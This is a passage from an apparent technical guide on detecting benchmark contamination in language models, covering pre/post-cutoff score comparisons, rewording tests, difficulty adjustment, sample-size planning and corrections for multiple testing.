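Exposure is 1 if the item appeared before the model's cutoff and 0 otherwise. Without the last term, the equation is the Rasch model, which psychologists use to score exams. Because each item has its own difficulty, the tester no longer has to assume that older and newer items are equally hard. The estimate of *δ* depends on items that some models could have seen and others couldn't, so the models can't all have the same cutoff. The equation still assumes that an item's difficulty is the same for every model.

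### False cutoffs

A tester can check any of these designs by repeating the analysis at a date when no drop in scores is expected. If an equally large drop appears there, the training cutoff is unlikely to have caused the drop seen at the cutoff.

Suppose a model's accuracy falls by one point a month because contests are getting harder. Comparing the six months before any date with the six months after it will show a drop of about 6 points. If the drop at the real cutoff is 15 points, only about 9 of them need another explanation. Each comparison at a false cutoff should use items from only one side of the real cutoff, since otherwise the drop at the real cutoff will affect the result.

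The same check can weaken the result for models A and B. Suppose A scores 36% on items from the first half of 2026 and 34% on items from the second half, while B scores 58% and 52%. B's gain over A shrinks from 22 points to 18. Neither model was trained on any of these items, so this 4-point drop over half a year is a false effect. The original comparison covered a full year, so the same trend could account for 8 of its 10 points.

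Another model's cutoff also works well as a false date. Li, Wang and colleagues plotted Brier scores by quarter and found that each model suddenly got worse at its own cutoff. GPT-5.1's score rose by about 0.13 after September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 after January 2025. If the questions had suddenly become harder, both models should have got worse at the same time.

Moving the date can also show whether a real drop has been missed. In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026), models ranked possible drug targets, and later clinical trials showed which choices were right. Some trials had been announced before the cutoff but started after it, so a model could have known about them. For the Llama models, whose cutoff is documented, the score changed by −0.008 after the cutoff (interval −0.035 to +0.019). When the first year after the cutoff, when such trials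 are most likely, was left out, the change was +0.012 (interval −0.027 to +0.050). Early announcements therefore don't seem to have hidden a large drop.

### A sweep over many years

Some researchers test a series of dates instead of one or two. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with 322 programming problems in which a program has to request hidden information while it runs. For each year, the paper plots the average success rate of each of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on all problems from that year or later. The rates change gradually, with no "cliff".

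That kind of average can hide a sudden drop in scores, because each point on the curve includes all later years. Suppose a benchmark has the same number of problems from every year between 2016 and 2025, and a model solves 40% of those from before its cutoff at the end of 2023 and 20% of those from after it.

| Year | Problems from that year only | Problems from that year or later |
|---|---|---|
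| 2020 | 40% | 33.3% |
| 2021 | 40% | 32.0% |
| 2022 | 40% | 30.0% |
| 2023 | 40% | 26.7% |
| 2024 | 20% | 20.0% |
| 2025 | 20% | 20.0% |

The yearly scores fall by 20 points at once. The cumulative scores start to decline years earlier, and their largest step is only 6.7 points. In general,

step at the cutoff = true drop × *n* / (*n* + *N*),

where *n* is the number of problems from the last year before the cutoff and *N* is the number from all the years after it. Here, that is 20 × 1/3. The more newer problems there are, the smaller the step becomes, although more newer problems should make a drop easier to find.

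For models with cutoffs around the start of 2025, the step would be at the far right of the curve, where few problems remain and chance matters most. The gradual curves in Li, Shen and colleagues are therefore weak evidence against memorization. They make a very large drop less likely but could easily hide a moderate one.

Yearly scores are more informative than a cumulative curve, and a reader can calculate them from the curve if the number of problems per year is public. In the example, the problems from 2023 onward average 26.7% over three years, and those from 2024 onward average 20% over two. The score for 2023 alone is 3 × 26.7 − 2 × 20, or 40%. A tester who examines every year should still use the developer's documents to choose the main comparison date beforehand, to avoid choosing a date because the score happened to drop there.

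## Checking whether difficulty or wording explains the result

Comparing a model's accuracy on items from before and after its training cutoff can mislead in two ways. Accuracy can be lower on the newer items even though the model has memorized nothing, and it can be the same on both sets even though the older items were in the training data.

### Drops without memorization

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, gave five leading models forecasting questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. They split each model's questions at the median date, as if that were the cutoff, and measured how far the model's Brier score beat the crowd's in each half. Four of the five models did significantly better on this measure in the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A tester who mistook the median date for the real cutoff would have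 reported memorization in all four.

Zhang and Stadie argue that a model does worse on later questions because its knowledge goes out of date. When they compared all five models on questions from the same months, March to July 2026, no gap exceeded 0.017. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. This fits their explanation, because a shorter period leaves less time for knowledge to age. But the shorter period also leaves out the first months after GPT-5.5's stated cutoff of December 2025, so training data that ran slightly past that date could also explain why its gap fell.

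A change in difficulty can produce an equally misleading drop in scores. For *RealMath*, Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) had a model write questions from theorems in research papers, then sorted the questions by how well older, weaker models answered them. OpenAI's o3 got 97.5% of the easy questions right and 27.9% of the hard ones. If one question in ten changed from easy to hard, o3's average would fall by about 7 points, or 0.1 × (97.5 − 27.9).

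### A benchmark where scores rose after the cutoff

*RealMath* also reports the opposite result for three models, which did better on questions from 2025 papers than on questions from 2022 papers, although only the 2022 papers could have been in their training data. The proposed explanation is that models train on a lot of mathematics from just before their cutoff and so know current topics better. This explanation fits GPT-4o mini poorly, because its stated cutoff of October 2023 is about 15 months from both groups of papers.

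In *Test of Time*, Zhang and colleagues checked whether this was a general pattern. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers dated May 2023 through June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions from the theorems, each with one definite answer that takes at least five steps to reach. A second model removed trivial questions and duplicates, and people rejected another 47, which left 1,643 questions. Monthly quotas kept the number of questions from each month roughly even.

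Eight models from four companies, with cutoffs from October 2023 to January 2025, answered the questions. Their accuracy rose by an average of 2.19 points after the cutoff (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78).

The interval is probably too narrow because it treats the results as 16 independent observations, one for each model in each subject, but all the models answered the same questions. If the later physics papers happened to yield easier questions, every model's physics score would rise. All eight physics scores did rise, by an average of 3.6 points. In mathematics the average rise was only 0.8 points, and two models did worse on newer questions (Llama 3.3 70B by 5.2 points and o3-mini by 3.5). The results are therefore much better evidence against a large, general drop than for a real rise.

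### Blanks from the same papers

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the models could not recall a theorem's source because turning the theorem into a question had disguised it. To check, they made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers by hiding five meaningful terms in each abstract. For example, in one abstract about a "Schur process", the model has to supply the kind of process.

On 2,000 blanks from 400 of the papers, accuracy was lower for papers from after the cutoff, by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout and 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These drops are small, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about two points if the blanks were split evenly between older and newer papers. That difference would be larger if a model that knows one term in an abstract tends to know the others.

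The results were clearer for blanks from the *RealMath* papers, where scores fell by 3.8 points for GPT-4o mini, 5.3 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the three models that had done better on the newer *RealMath* questions, so the direction of the change depended on the type of question. Memorization could explain the drops, but newer abstracts may use terms that were rare when the training data ended. Those terms would make the blanks harder even for a model that had seen none of the abstracts.

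### Rewording existing benchmarks

The same paper also tested the effect of wording on problems written by people. The researchers used o4-mini to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to March 2024, changing the names, symbols and setting but keeping the algorithm. For example, a task about two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about two weights in a list. GPT-4o and GPT-4 had shown a drop on the original problems but showed no clear drop on the reworded ones. The researchers could not repeat the test on the model with the steepest fall on LiveCodeBench, a DeepSeek model, because it was no longer available to them.

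The loss of a drop can mean several things. Suppose a model scores 60% on older problems and 40% on newer ones, and rewording changes those scores in one of three ways:

| Older problems, reworded | Newer problems, reworded | Likely reason the drop disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 41% | The new wording blocked recall |
| 60% | 59% | The new wording made the newer problems easier |
| 15% | 14% | The reworded problems are too hard, or their tests are faulty |

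Only the first case is evidence that the model had been recalling the older problems. A tester who reports just the difference between older and newer scores can't tell the three cases apart.

For the third test, Zhang and colleagues made multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's dated lists of current events. This time, o4-mini reworded the questions but not the answer options.

| Model | Drop with original wording | Drop after rewording |
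|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.65 points | 0.62 points |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 points | −2.81 points (a rise) |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.59 points | 4.99 points |

About two thirds of GPT-4o mini's drop remained on the reworded questions. This is expected, because a model can't know about an event that happened after its training data ended, however the question is worded. GPT-4's result is surprising because it did better on reworded questions about events it had no way to know. It must have guessed well from the options, or the newer questions were easier, or chance played a large part. These questions measure the age of a model's knowledge more than whether it memorized a benchmark.

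### Tracing answers back to training documents

The last experiment in *Test of Time* uses influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of a given answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more in training. They do this without retraining the model, by comparing how training on the document and training on the answer would each adjust the model's parameters.

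The method requires access to the training data, so the researchers used OLMo 2, an open model with public data. They chose 40 research papers known to be in that data and made one fill-in-the-blank question and one model-written question from each. For every question, they ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by influence on the answer.

| The source paper ranked | Fill-in-the-blank questions | Model-written questions |
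|---|---|---|
| First | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| In the top three | 100% | 25% |

This supports the view that model-written questions have a weaker link to their sources. Some link remains, because the source ranked first 7 times in 40, while a randomly ranked paper would come first once in 10,000 tries.

The test is less informative about memorization. A fill-in-the-blank question and its abstract share almost all their words, and this overlap alone may rank the abstract highly even if the model can't recall it. Running the same test on papers outside the training data would show how much of the ranking comes from wording alone. High influence also doesn't show that the model would have answered incorrectly without the document.

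### What the authors conclude

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the post-cutoff drop is highly sensitive to how testers write the questions, so testers should describe their method in detail and check the result in other ways. They say they are not concluding that a model without a drop is free of contamination, and they do not claim to know why scores rose after the cutoff. They raise the possibility that the growing number of papers includes more trivial ones, which would make the newer questions easier.

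The lack of a drop on newer questions may correctly indicate that recall hasn't inflated a model's score, even if the model has read the papers behind the older questions. This would happen if the model couldn't use what it remembers from a paper on a rewritten question. The flat result wouldn't show whether the paper was in the training data. It would mislead about the score only if recall still helped on older questions while something else, such as easier newer questions, canceled the difference.

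Zhang and Stadie show that forecasts and outcomes alone can't establish how much recall inflates a model's performance. If a model's average Brier score before its cutoff is 0.15, they prove that the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.85, and adding more questions doesn't narrow the range. In practice the range is smaller. If the model without recall would do no worse than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25, the inflation is at most 0.10, but that still allows for anything from no effect to a large one.

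They also give a reason to doubt that rewording removes all the inflation. In their model, recall pulls a forecast part of the way toward the true outcome:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome.

Recall multiplies the error by 1 − *w*. The Brier score squares the error, so recall multiplies the score by (1 − *w*)², removing a share *w*(2 − *w*) of the score the model would get without it. If rewording halves the pull from *w* = 1 to *w* = 0.5, three quarters of the inflation remains. Zhang and Stadie checked this formula by planting known outcomes in one model's training data. It was fairly accurate except on the hardest questions, where it predicted too much inflation.

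### Measuring what rewording does to difficulty

A tester can measure how much rewording alone changes scores by testing a model that has not seen the items. Xiao and Cheng did this with the common-sense benchmark HellaSwag. Uncontaminated Llama 2 models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items, as large a gap as in models deliberately trained on the test, because the new wording had made the items harder. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtract the uncontaminated model's gap from the gap of the model being tested.

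They checked the correction on Llama 2 models with known contamination. Across four benchmarks, the corrected gap was 18.7 points for models trained on the test items and −1.2 points for models trained on only the official practice items. The method failed for models trained on the reworded test, where the gap was −9.1 points, because those models had memorized the items used as the clean comparison. Comparing their scores on the reworded items with their scores on newly written ones revealed this contamination.

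If no clean model is available, the newer items can take its place. Rewording should change the difficulty of older and newer items by similar amounts, so any extra loss on the older ones points to recall. *AlgoBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, provides the numbers for such a comparison:

| | Problems from 2020 | Problems from 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original versions | 82.4% | 63.8% | −18.6 points |
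| Loss on altered versions | 38.2 points | 23.1 points | −15.1 points |
| Implied score on altered versions | 44.2% | 40.7% | −3.5 points |

*AlgoBench* treats the whole loss on altered versions as a measure of possible memorization. This is an overestimate, because GPT-4o lost 23.1 points even on problems from 2024, which came out after its stated cutoff, so the altered versions must be harder. Its loss on older problems was 15.1 points larger, and that difference is a better estimate of the effect of recall. From the older problems to those from 2024, scores fell by 18.6 points on the originals but only 3.5 points on the altered versions. Rising difficulty therefore explains little of the fall on the originals, unless the alterations became easier to handle over the years.

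### Human solve rates

People's scores on a test show how difficult it is, and they don't depend on any model's training data. Balunovic and colleagues used such scores to compare the 2024 and 2025 editions of two mathematics contests. If contestants at a given rank scored 70% one year and 60% the next, a model that scored 60% on the later edition should score about 70% on the earlier one.

Many models did better on the 2024 AIME than this comparison predicted, often by 10–20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B exceeded its prediction by about 40%. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest that is probably less common in training data. This makes memorization a more convincing explanation, because a general mismatch between difficulty for humans and difficulty for models should have affected both contests. The AIME gaps may be underestimates, since older versions of eight of the 2025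 problems were already online.

When each item has its own solve rate, the tester can group items by difficulty and reweight the newer ones to match the older set:

adjusted newer accuracy = Σ (share of older items at a level × accuracy on newer items at that level).

In the first section's example, a model solved 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones, and three quarters of the older items were easy. Its adjusted accuracy on the newer items is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, the same as its accuracy on the older items, so the apparent 20-point drop disappears.

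This check is only as reliable as the human difficulty ratings it uses. Problems can look easier because contestants have improved from one year to the next or because a contest has attracted stronger entrants. The ratings may also be a poor guide to difficulty for a model, which may easily do long calculations that tire people but have trouble with a diagram they grasp at a glance.

### Item response theory

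Item response theory estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each item together. Its simplest form is the Rasch model from the previous section. Written as a probability instead of log-odds, the chance that a model with ability *θ* solves an item of difficulty *b* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses a version of this model that also estimates each item's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. An item that strong models fail almost as often as weak ones has low discrimination and is little help in measuring the ability of either.

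Suppose the older items have a difficulty of 0 and the newer ones 0.5, as estimated from clean models. The model under test scores 80% on the older items and 60% on the newer ones. Its ability should be estimated from the newer score, which recall can't inflate. A score of 60% corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, so its ability is 0.41 + 0.5 = 0.91. A model of that ability should solve 71% of the older items. Greater difficulty therefore explains about 11 points of the 20-point drop and leaves about 9 unexplained.

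Difficulty estimates are unreliable if they come from models that have memorized the older items, because memorized items look easier than they are. *BenchMarker* (2026), which estimated difficulty from the results of ten language models, found that contaminated items had lower estimated difficulty than others. This could also be because easy items are copied more often, but either way the tester can't assume the estimates are accurate. The same problem affects difficulty levels based on the scores of older models, as in *RealMath*, unless those models predate the items.

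### Models that saw neither set

A difference-in-differences comparison measures changes in difficulty using a model that saw neither set, but the relationship between two models' scores may not be linear. *ConStat* (2024) therefore fits a curve to several reference models' scores on two sets of items and uses it to predict the tested model's score.

A model that has seen none of the test problems can still be a poor reference. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-4o's drop on LiveCodeBench with the drops of newer models. The newer models' training cutoffs came after the whole period studied, so recall should have helped them about equally before and after GPT-4o's cutoff. GPT-4o's drop was 9.0 points larger than theirs. When Zhang and Stadie instead used an old version of GPT-4 that had seen none of the problems, the estimate rose to between 14.5 and 16.8 points. They do not rely on this larger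 estimate because the old model's scores rose and fell over time quite differently from GPT-4o's.

They also compared problems of equal difficulty. GPT-4o's estimate stayed at 8.9 points (interval 1.5 to 16.6). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 9.5 to 7.9, and its interval of −0.2 to 15.6 includes zero, so chance could explain the estimate. GPT-5 was compared with newer reference models in the same way but without matching for difficulty, and its estimate was −11.9 points. Recall of the older problems can't plausibly cause a negative estimate. The reference models had improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems, which violated the assumption that changes in difficulty affect all the models alike.

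### Reading the pattern of results

The table assumes enough items to make chance an unlikely explanation. "Clean models" are models of similar strength that saw neither set.

| Pattern | Readings it allows |
|---|---|
| Accuracy drops, and clean models drop equally | The newer items are harder; there is no sign of memorization |
| Accuracy drops, and clean models stay level | Memorization; or a change in the items that affects only the tested model |
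| Accuracy declines gradually, with no step at the cutoff | Rising difficulty; aging knowledge; training data that thins out before the cutoff |
| Rewording removes the drop by lowering the older score | The model recalled the original wording; or rewording made the older items harder |
| Rewording removes the drop by raising the newer score | Rewording made the newer items easier |
| The drop remains after rewording | The model recalls the answer or method despite the new wording; the newer items are harder or need newer facts |
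| There is no drop with either wording | Recall doesn't help; easier newer items cancel its effect; the model saw both sets |
| Accuracy rises after the cutoff | The newer items are easier; later training included them |

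## Deciding how many new items are enough

Before running the model, a tester can check whether a set of newer items is large enough to be useful by calculating how far chance is likely to move the score.

### The standard error of a drop

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible items. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the score on the whole pool. For a drop between two separate sets of items, it is

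SE = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where *p*₁ is the accuracy on *n*₁ older items and *p*₂ the accuracy on *n*₂ newer ones.

Suppose a model scores 80% on 400 older items and 70% on 50 newer ones. The standard error of the 10-point drop is √(0.16/400 + 0.21/50) = 0.068, or 6.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −3.3 to 23.3 points. The data are therefore compatible with no drop or with a drop of more than 20 points.

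This interval relies on a normal approximation, which works poorly for small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova ran simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) in which nominal 95% intervals for accuracy on 100 items contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The approximation fails when a model solves all 30 problems in a contest, because it gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 89% to 100% in that case. For the 10-point drop, a version of the Wilson interval for differences runs from −1.7 to 24.2 points, so the conclusion stays the same.

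### Planning the size of the newer set

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true drop has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With 50 newer items, this means a true drop of 19 points. A true drop of 10 points would reach significance only about 31% of the time.

Solving for the number of newer items gives

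*n*₂ = *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / [(drop/2.80)² − *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁].

With 400 older items, detecting a 10-point drop requires 0.21/(0.00128 − 0.0004), or about 240, newer items. The table gives the number needed for other drops from an older score of 80%.

| True drop | With 400 older items | With 2,000 older items |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 50 | 50 |
| 15 points | 90 | 80 |
| 10 points | 240 | 175 |
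| 5 points | No number is enough | 790 |

With only 400 older items, the older score is too uncertain for a test to have 80% power to detect a 5-point drop, however many newer items are added. Adding older items is usually easy, but it helps much less once most of the error comes from the newer set.

### Items that share a source

The formula assumes the items are independent. Five questions about one passage, or 15 problems from one exam paper, tend to be easy or hard together and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated items. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

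For planning, the variance (the square of the standard error) can be multiplied by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Here *m* is the number of items per source, and *ρ* is the correlation between results on items from the same source. Suppose both sets in the example have five items per source and *ρ* is 0.1. The design effect is then 1.4, the standard error rises from 6.8 to 8.0 points, and the tester needs about 410 newer items instead of 240.

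Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much more scores vary when test problems come from fewer sources. On GSM-Symbolic, which creates many variants of each arithmetic problem from a template, the standard deviation of scores across repeated draws was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points for ten variants from each of ten templates. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks drawn at random.

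Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few sources. Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole sources, and the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two software projects. Temporal holdouts often have this problem because the newest items may all come from one or two contests. Qiu's remedy is to estimate *ρ* from earlier results and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. The estimate can come from past contests, preferably using results from models trained before the problems were published, since memorization could distort it.

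### Running the model several times

A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Averaging several runs reduces this source of error, but it can't reduce the error from having sampled these items and not others. With *K* runs per item, the variance of a score is

(variance in difficulty between items + average variance between runs / *K*) / *n*.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items. Running each item twice reduces the variance by a third and running it four times reduces it by half, but even unlimited runs can't reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller warns that counting every answer as a separate item makes the interval too narrow. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, isn't a good substitute for extra runs because it can change the score itself.

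*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much averaging can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Averaging lowers the smallest significant difference between two scores near 50% on separate sets of that size from 11 points to 8. For two models tested on the same problems, it falls from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

### Two models on the same items

Comparing two models on the same items is more precise because an unusually hard item tends to lower both scores. This pairing isn't possible when measuring a single model's post-cutoff drop, since the older and newer items are different. A difference-in-differences comparison, which compares the two models' drops, can use it because both models answer every item.

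That comparison gave a difference of 10 points in the earlier example of models A and B. With 100 items from each year, the standard error would be 9.6 points if the tester ignored the pairing, or 7.5 points with pairing if the two models' results on the same items have a correlation of 0.4. Detecting a true difference of 10 points with 80% power would take about 435 items per year with pairing and 725 without it. Removing the effect of difficulty this way therefore requires more newer items than measuring the plain drop.

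### A contest of 30 problems

The 2025 AIME had two papers of 15 problems each. If a model scores 80% on the 2024 contest and 70% on the 2025 one, the standard error of the drop is 11.1 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop, the true drop would have to be 31 points, or about 22 points if averaging four runs halves the variance.

In Balunovic and colleagues' comparison with human contestants, QwQ-Preview-32B's excess of about 40% on the older contest is therefore hard to attribute to chance. The other models' gaps of 10–20% are each much weaker evidence. Finding such gaps in many models adds less evidence than it seems to, because all the models answered the same 60 problems.

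Balunovic and colleagues ran each model four times per problem and treated all the answers as independent, a practice Miller warns against. Their interval for GPT-5's average over four contests is 91.25% ± 2.4 points, based on 520 answers to 130 problems. If the four answers to each problem always agreed, the margin would be 4.9 points. The correct margin probably lies between the two.

MathArena defends small contests on the grounds that people use them to rank human contestants, and that AIME, HMMT and CMIMC rank models similarly, with correlations above 80%. It also reports that the average score barely changed across repeated sets of four answers. The similar rankings are good evidence that a small contest can separate strong models from weak ones. But detecting a 10-point drop in one model's score takes more precision, and rerunning the same problems doesn't show how the score would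 change with 30 different problems.

### Clean items are scarce

The cleanest test items are those published after the model's release, so evaluators have to wait for them to accumulate. Four short-answer contests listed by Balunovic and colleagues supply 130 problems a year, all between February and May. At that rate, collecting 240 takes almost two years. LeetCode publishes roughly 350 problems a year, so collecting 240 from it would take about eight months.

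By then, the model may no longer be of much interest. Balunovic and colleagues stop testing a model once its developer releases a strictly better version. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and had a successor by early November, so none of the four contests took place while it was the newest version.

Including items from the uncertain months around the cutoff gives the tester a larger set sooner, but the model may have seen some of them. Suppose the tester adds 100 such items to the 50 clean ones, and the model has seen 30 of the 100. If the model saw 90% of the older items and the true drop is 10 points, the expected drop on the combined set is 7.8 points. The standard error also falls, from 6.8 to 4.2 points, and the chance of a significant result rises from 31% to about 46%. The larger set is better for detecting memorization but worse for measuring how much memorization raises the score.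 A tester who uses it should also report the score on the clean items separately.

### Inoue and Kilian on held-out periods

Economists have long debated whether held-out data are worth this loss of precision. Inoue and Kilian (2005), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, dispute the then-common view that a relationship found in the full data, such as one between dividends and later share returns, deserves little trust unless it also holds in a period left out of the fitting.

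They argue that full-sample and held-out tests both produce false positives at the intended rate if the researcher tests one predictor and uses the correct significance threshold. Extra coefficients improve the fit, but the standard threshold already allows for that. Splitting the data, however, leaves less information for each part of the analysis. In the single-predictor simulations in their 2002 draft, the full-sample tests had more power than the held-out tests in every case. A real relationship can therefore be significant in the full data but not in the held-out period.

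They also argue that holding out data doesn't prevent data mining, their term for data snooping. Once researchers see the held-out result, they can try another predictor and publish whichever works. The same thing can happen unintentionally if several researchers each try one predictor and journals publish only the successes. Both kinds of test then need stricter thresholds, which the next section covers. Inoue and Rossi, in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, raise the same concern about trying several estimation windows. The equivalent for temporal holdouts is trying several dividing dates.

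The argument for using all the data applies only partly to language models. Inoue and Kilian study linear models with a known number of coefficients, so they can calculate how much fitting improves the result by chance. Nobody can do the same calculation for a model that may have memorized an unknown share of the older items. Adding older items makes the model's score more precise but doesn't remove the inflation from memorization. A score of 80% on 400 older items has a standard error of 2 points, but memorization could have raised it by 20 points.

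A small set of newer items may have too little power to detect a real gain. Suppose a new model scores 65% and its predecessor 60%, and the difference is significant on thousands of older items. On 100 newer items, the unpaired standard error of the same 5-point gain is 6.8 points, so the gain would usually not be significant even if it carried over completely. Losing significance on the newer items therefore isn't evidence that memorization caused the gain.

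### Reporting a small or uncertain drop

Finding no significant drop is equally weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized anything. In the original example, a test with 50 newer items misses a true 10-point drop more than two thirds of the time. *BudgetBench* (2026) notes that a confidence interval containing zero "establishes neither equality nor equivalence". Memorization also may not cause a drop, as the first section explained.

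To show that any drop is small, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester chooses a margin in advance, such as 10 points, and checks whether the whole 90% interval for the drop lies between −10 and +10. The 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that compressed models matched their originals and found that none had declared a numerical margin in advance.

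*NOLLI* (2026) uses a 10-point margin to compare models on separate sets of English and Korean puzzles. All 12 models passed. On a subset of matched puzzles, four of them had statistically significant differences, but these were at most 4.8 points, which shows that a difference can be real but too small to matter.

Equivalence is hard to show with few newer items. If a model scores 80% on both 400 older and 50 newer items, the 90% interval for the difference is ±9.9 points, just inside the margin. One more wrong answer on the newer items would push the interval past the margin, and the equivalence test would fail.

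A tester concerned only about inflated scores can test just the upper limit. If the true drop is zero, about 130 newer items give an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of 10 points or more. Testing both limits takes about 210 items. Singh's planning formula uses a multiplier of 0.84, which gives 80% power for one limit but only about 60% for both. Testing both with 80% power requires a multiplier of 1.28.

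If no margin is an obvious choice, the tester can report the smallest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different measurement. For the 10-point drop, that margin is the upper limit of 10 + 1.645 × 6.8, or about 21 points. A useful report would give the 10-point estimate, its 95% interval of −3 to 23 points, and the number of items and sources in each set. It would also say that the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the drop was 19 points or more.

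## Correcting for having tried many models and many dates

The previous section's interval of −3 to 23 points around a 10-point drop is valid if the tester measured one model at one date, both chosen in advance, but misleading if the tester measured 20 models, or tried 20 dates, and reported only the largest drop. This is data snooping, which means trying many models, rules or dates on the same data and reporting the best result as if it were the only one.

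### The best of 20 equal checkpoints

Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints (copies of a model from different points in its training) and tests each on 100 items. All 20 have a true accuracy of 60%, so each score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 points. If their errors are independent, the highest of *N* scores is less than *x* standard errors above 60% only when all *N* of them are. The probability of that is

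P(highest score below *x*) = Φ(*x*)^*N*,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average of the highest score then follows from

expected maximum = ∫ *x* × *N* × *φ*(*x*) × Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*,

where *φ* is the normal density. For 20 checkpoints this comes to 1.87 standard errors, so the best one is expected to score 60 + 1.87 × 4.9 = 69%. The extra nine points are pure luck.

| Checkpoints tried | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Best score on 100 items | Best score on 1,000 items |
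|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 65.7% | 61.8% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 69.1% | 62.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 75.9% | 65.0% |

In practice, all the checkpoints take the same 100 items, and they tend to fail the same ones. An easy set of items raises every score together, which doesn't help one checkpoint beat another. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of *ρ*, the expected best score is

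60 + 1.87 × 4.9 × √(1 − *ρ*).

It falls to 66.5% for a correlation of 0.5 and to 64.1% for 0.8, because the shared part of the error moves all 20 scores up or down by the same amount.

Checkpoints may also differ in ability. If their true accuracies have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 3 points, and their errors are independent, the best score is expected to be about 70.7%. The top-scoring checkpoint has a true accuracy of 62.9% on average, so choosing it gains about 2.9 points over the average checkpoint, while the other 7.8 points of its lead are luck.

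This luck can look like memorization. If the developer picks the best of 20 equally capable checkpoints by their scores on older items, the chosen checkpoint's expected score is 69% on those items and 60% on newer ones, a 9-point drop even though it has memorized nothing. To separate luck from memorization, the tester can set aside some older items and not use them to choose the checkpoint. If the chosen checkpoint scores 75% on the items used to choose it, 68% on the other older items and 60% on the newer ones, selection probably explains about 7 points of the drop. Recall or difficulty needs to explain only the remaining 8 points.

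### White's Reality Check

With 20 tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.25%. It works whether or not the tests are independent, but it is too strict when the candidates give similar results. *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* (Romano and Wolf, 2005) describes the extreme case in which all the candidates have identical *p*-values and no correction is needed.

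The econometrician Halbert White offered a less wasteful method. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, estimates from the data how the candidates' results vary together. He developed it for forecasts, but it also works for a leaderboard:

1. Choose a baseline model in advance. For each candidate and item, record 1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is the candidate's lead, *f*.
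2. State the null hypothesis that no candidate's true lead is above zero.
3. Calculate the test statistic, *V* = the largest value of √*n* × *f* among the candidates, where *n* is the number of items.
4. Draw *n* items at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep all the models' answers to an item together. Calculate each candidate's lead in this resample, *f*\*.
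5. Subtract the candidate's original lead and take the largest result: *V*\* = the largest value of √*n* × (*f*\* − *f*).
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at least 500 times. The *p*-value is the share of resamples in which *V*\* is larger than *V*.

The subtraction in step 5 is called recentering. The leads in the resamples vary around the original leads, but the test must compare against how they would vary if no candidate were better than the baseline. Recentering moves every candidate's average lead to zero without changing the size of the variation. Keeping the answers together in step 4 preserves the correlations between the models, so a hundred nearly identical checkpoints count as little more than one.

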